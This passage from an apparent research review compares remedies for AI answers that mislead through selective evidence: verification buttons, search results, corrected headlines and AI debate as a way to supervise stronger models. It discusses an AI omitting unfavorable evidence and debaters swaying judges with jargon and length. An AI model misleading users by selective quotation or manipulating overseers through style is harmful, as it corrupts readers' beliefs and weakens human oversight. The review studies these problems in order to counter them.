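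This kind of highlighting is unlikely to expose selective evidence. The colors show the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote, and a model copying a sentence from a page in its context should assign each word a high probability. The quotation from the favorable migraine trial would probably be green, which might even make it more convincing.

Verification buttons leave the checking to the reader. In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, 477 people asked an AI health assistant a question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy. Some saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to check whether evidence backed the answer, some had to click it to continue, and the rest had no way to check. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that the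 icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so.

People who already doubted the answer may have been more likely to click, in which case the difference between clickers and others overstates the button's effect. Comparing everyone who had to click with everyone who had no button would avoid this. The assistant was also always wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether checking would preserve trust in a correct answer. And a button that checks whether evidence supports a claim wouldn't catch a selective quotation, which does support the claim.

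### Search results beside the answer

Showing people other sources gives them evidence as well as a reason for doubt. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Catch Me if You Search*. Each of 560 Americans rated nine AI answers to general questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. Three answers were accurate, three contained a subtle error and three were badly wrong. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run their own search.

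| Average rated accuracy (1–5) | Answer only | Google results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Answers with a subtle error | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Badly wrong answers | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered people's ratings of false answers without lowering their ratings of accurate ones. Searching for themselves also made people trust the accurate answers more. But the drop in ratings for false answers was modest, and even with search results, people rated the subtly wrong answers above the middle of the scale.

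The search results contained a correct answer about 91% of the time, which is probably why they helped. They also came from a search for the question rather than from sources the AI chose. That independence could matter even more when the evidence is selective. A search for whether the supplement relieves migraine might turn up the review that the AI omitted, while a reader who follows the AI's link will find only the favorable trial. But nobody tested selective answers here, and a search can also return one-sided pages.

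Developers may have little incentive to add search results. Participants who had them rated the AI 3.3 out of 5 overall, while those who saw only its answers rated it 3.55.

### Headlines with the context restored

The most direct remedy is to put the missing information into the text. *When News Headlines Go Wrong* (Rony, 2025), a University of Maryland dissertation, describes an experiment in which 399 people each read three headlines, either misleading or corrected. Some corrections restored context, changing "Sleeping with the light on may be harmful to you" to a warning about "moderate light". Others added a sign of uncertainty, such as "pending confirmation", or removed sensational words. Participants answered one question about each headline's meaning and rated its credibility.

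| Correction | Correct readings out of 3, misleading and corrected | Credibility, misleading and corrected (average near 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Context restored | 0.88 and 1.97 | 0.17 and 0.21 |
| Uncertainty added | 0.78 and 2.03 | 0.13 and 0.43 |
| Sensational words removed | 0.81 and 1.82 | −1.17 and 0.28 |

Restoring a headline's missing context more than doubled the number of correct readings but barely changed how credible readers found it, although they evidently noticed sensational wording and marked it down. Raters who score AI answers on how credible they seem would probably miss similar omissions.

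The gains in understanding are probably larger than a typical correction would achieve. Rony first tried the headlines on 20 people and reworded three of the nine pairs because the corrected version had not done well enough or had not clearly beaten the misleading one. The questions also tested how people understood the headline, not what they believed. Every original headline was misleading, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an editor adds caveats to a fair one, where too many could make readers doubt a well-established finding.

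The corrections did not make people less interested in reading or sharing the articles, so editors who correct a headline need not expect to lose readers.

Crowd-written notes, such as those users add to posts on X, can also supply context, but they appear below the claim and leave it unchanged. Ecker and colleagues' work on headlines suggests that a note may help less than rewriting the claim. Rony's results therefore don't apply directly to such notes.

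### An opponent who argues the other side

A second AI can also supply missing evidence by arguing against the first. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed such debates in 2018 to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the experiments that followed. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make judges more accurate on questions about a text to which they lacked full access. Debate did better in later experiments where the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. There, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and more so when the debaters were more persuasive. A reader who doesn't open an answer's sources is in a similar position to those judges.

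*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing cited answers, because GPT-4o was given reference sources on COVID-19 claims and argued with citations. Half of the 68 human judges had mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were skeptical. They decided whether each claim was true before and after hearing either a debate or a single adviser that was right half the time. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

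The averages hide what each side of the argument did. For judges with mainstream views, the published figures allow a comparison between hearing one side and hearing both:

| What the judges heard | Correct beliefs lost | Wrong beliefs corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Only the true side | 9% | 78% |
| Only the false side | 61% | 9% |
| Both sides | 13% | 43% |

An opponent protected these judges well against the false side, but also made the true side much less effective at correcting mistakes. Debate therefore reduces belief in accurate answers as well as misleading ones. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the single adviser is right. If about 64% of the judges start out right, as they did here, hearing only the true side leaves about 86% of them right, hearing only the false side leaves 29%, and a debate leaves 71%. The break-even point is

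29 + p × (86 − 29) = 71, which gives p ≈ 74%.

By this estimate, these judges would be more accurate with an adviser than with a debate if the adviser were right more than about three-quarters of the time. The estimate is rough because some figures come from only about 40 sessions. Still, a developer whose model is usually right could make users less accurate by adding an opponent to every answer.

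Restoring omitted evidence should mislead readers less than appointing an opponent. An opponent must find something to say even if nearly all the evidence is against its side, and readers may take two cases of equal length to be equally strong. Someone restoring evidence to a complete answer would have nothing to add. Rahman and colleagues didn't test this. In their study, the side that was wrong may also have made false claims as well as selective ones, so the 61% doesn't measure the effect of accurate quotations alone.

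Carro and colleagues tested debates on unfamiliar technologies with 507 people, without giving the debaters any special source. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. Part of the gain may be chance, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and people who change their answers at random move back towards 50%. Two more groups read debates and then discussed them with others. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59% before any discussion, so debate probably helps people, but not by much.

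Debate was less dependable for AI judges. Reading both sides' arguments raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who replaces human raters with a cheap model can't assume that debate will make its ratings more accurate.

Style can also sway human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which techniques such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.
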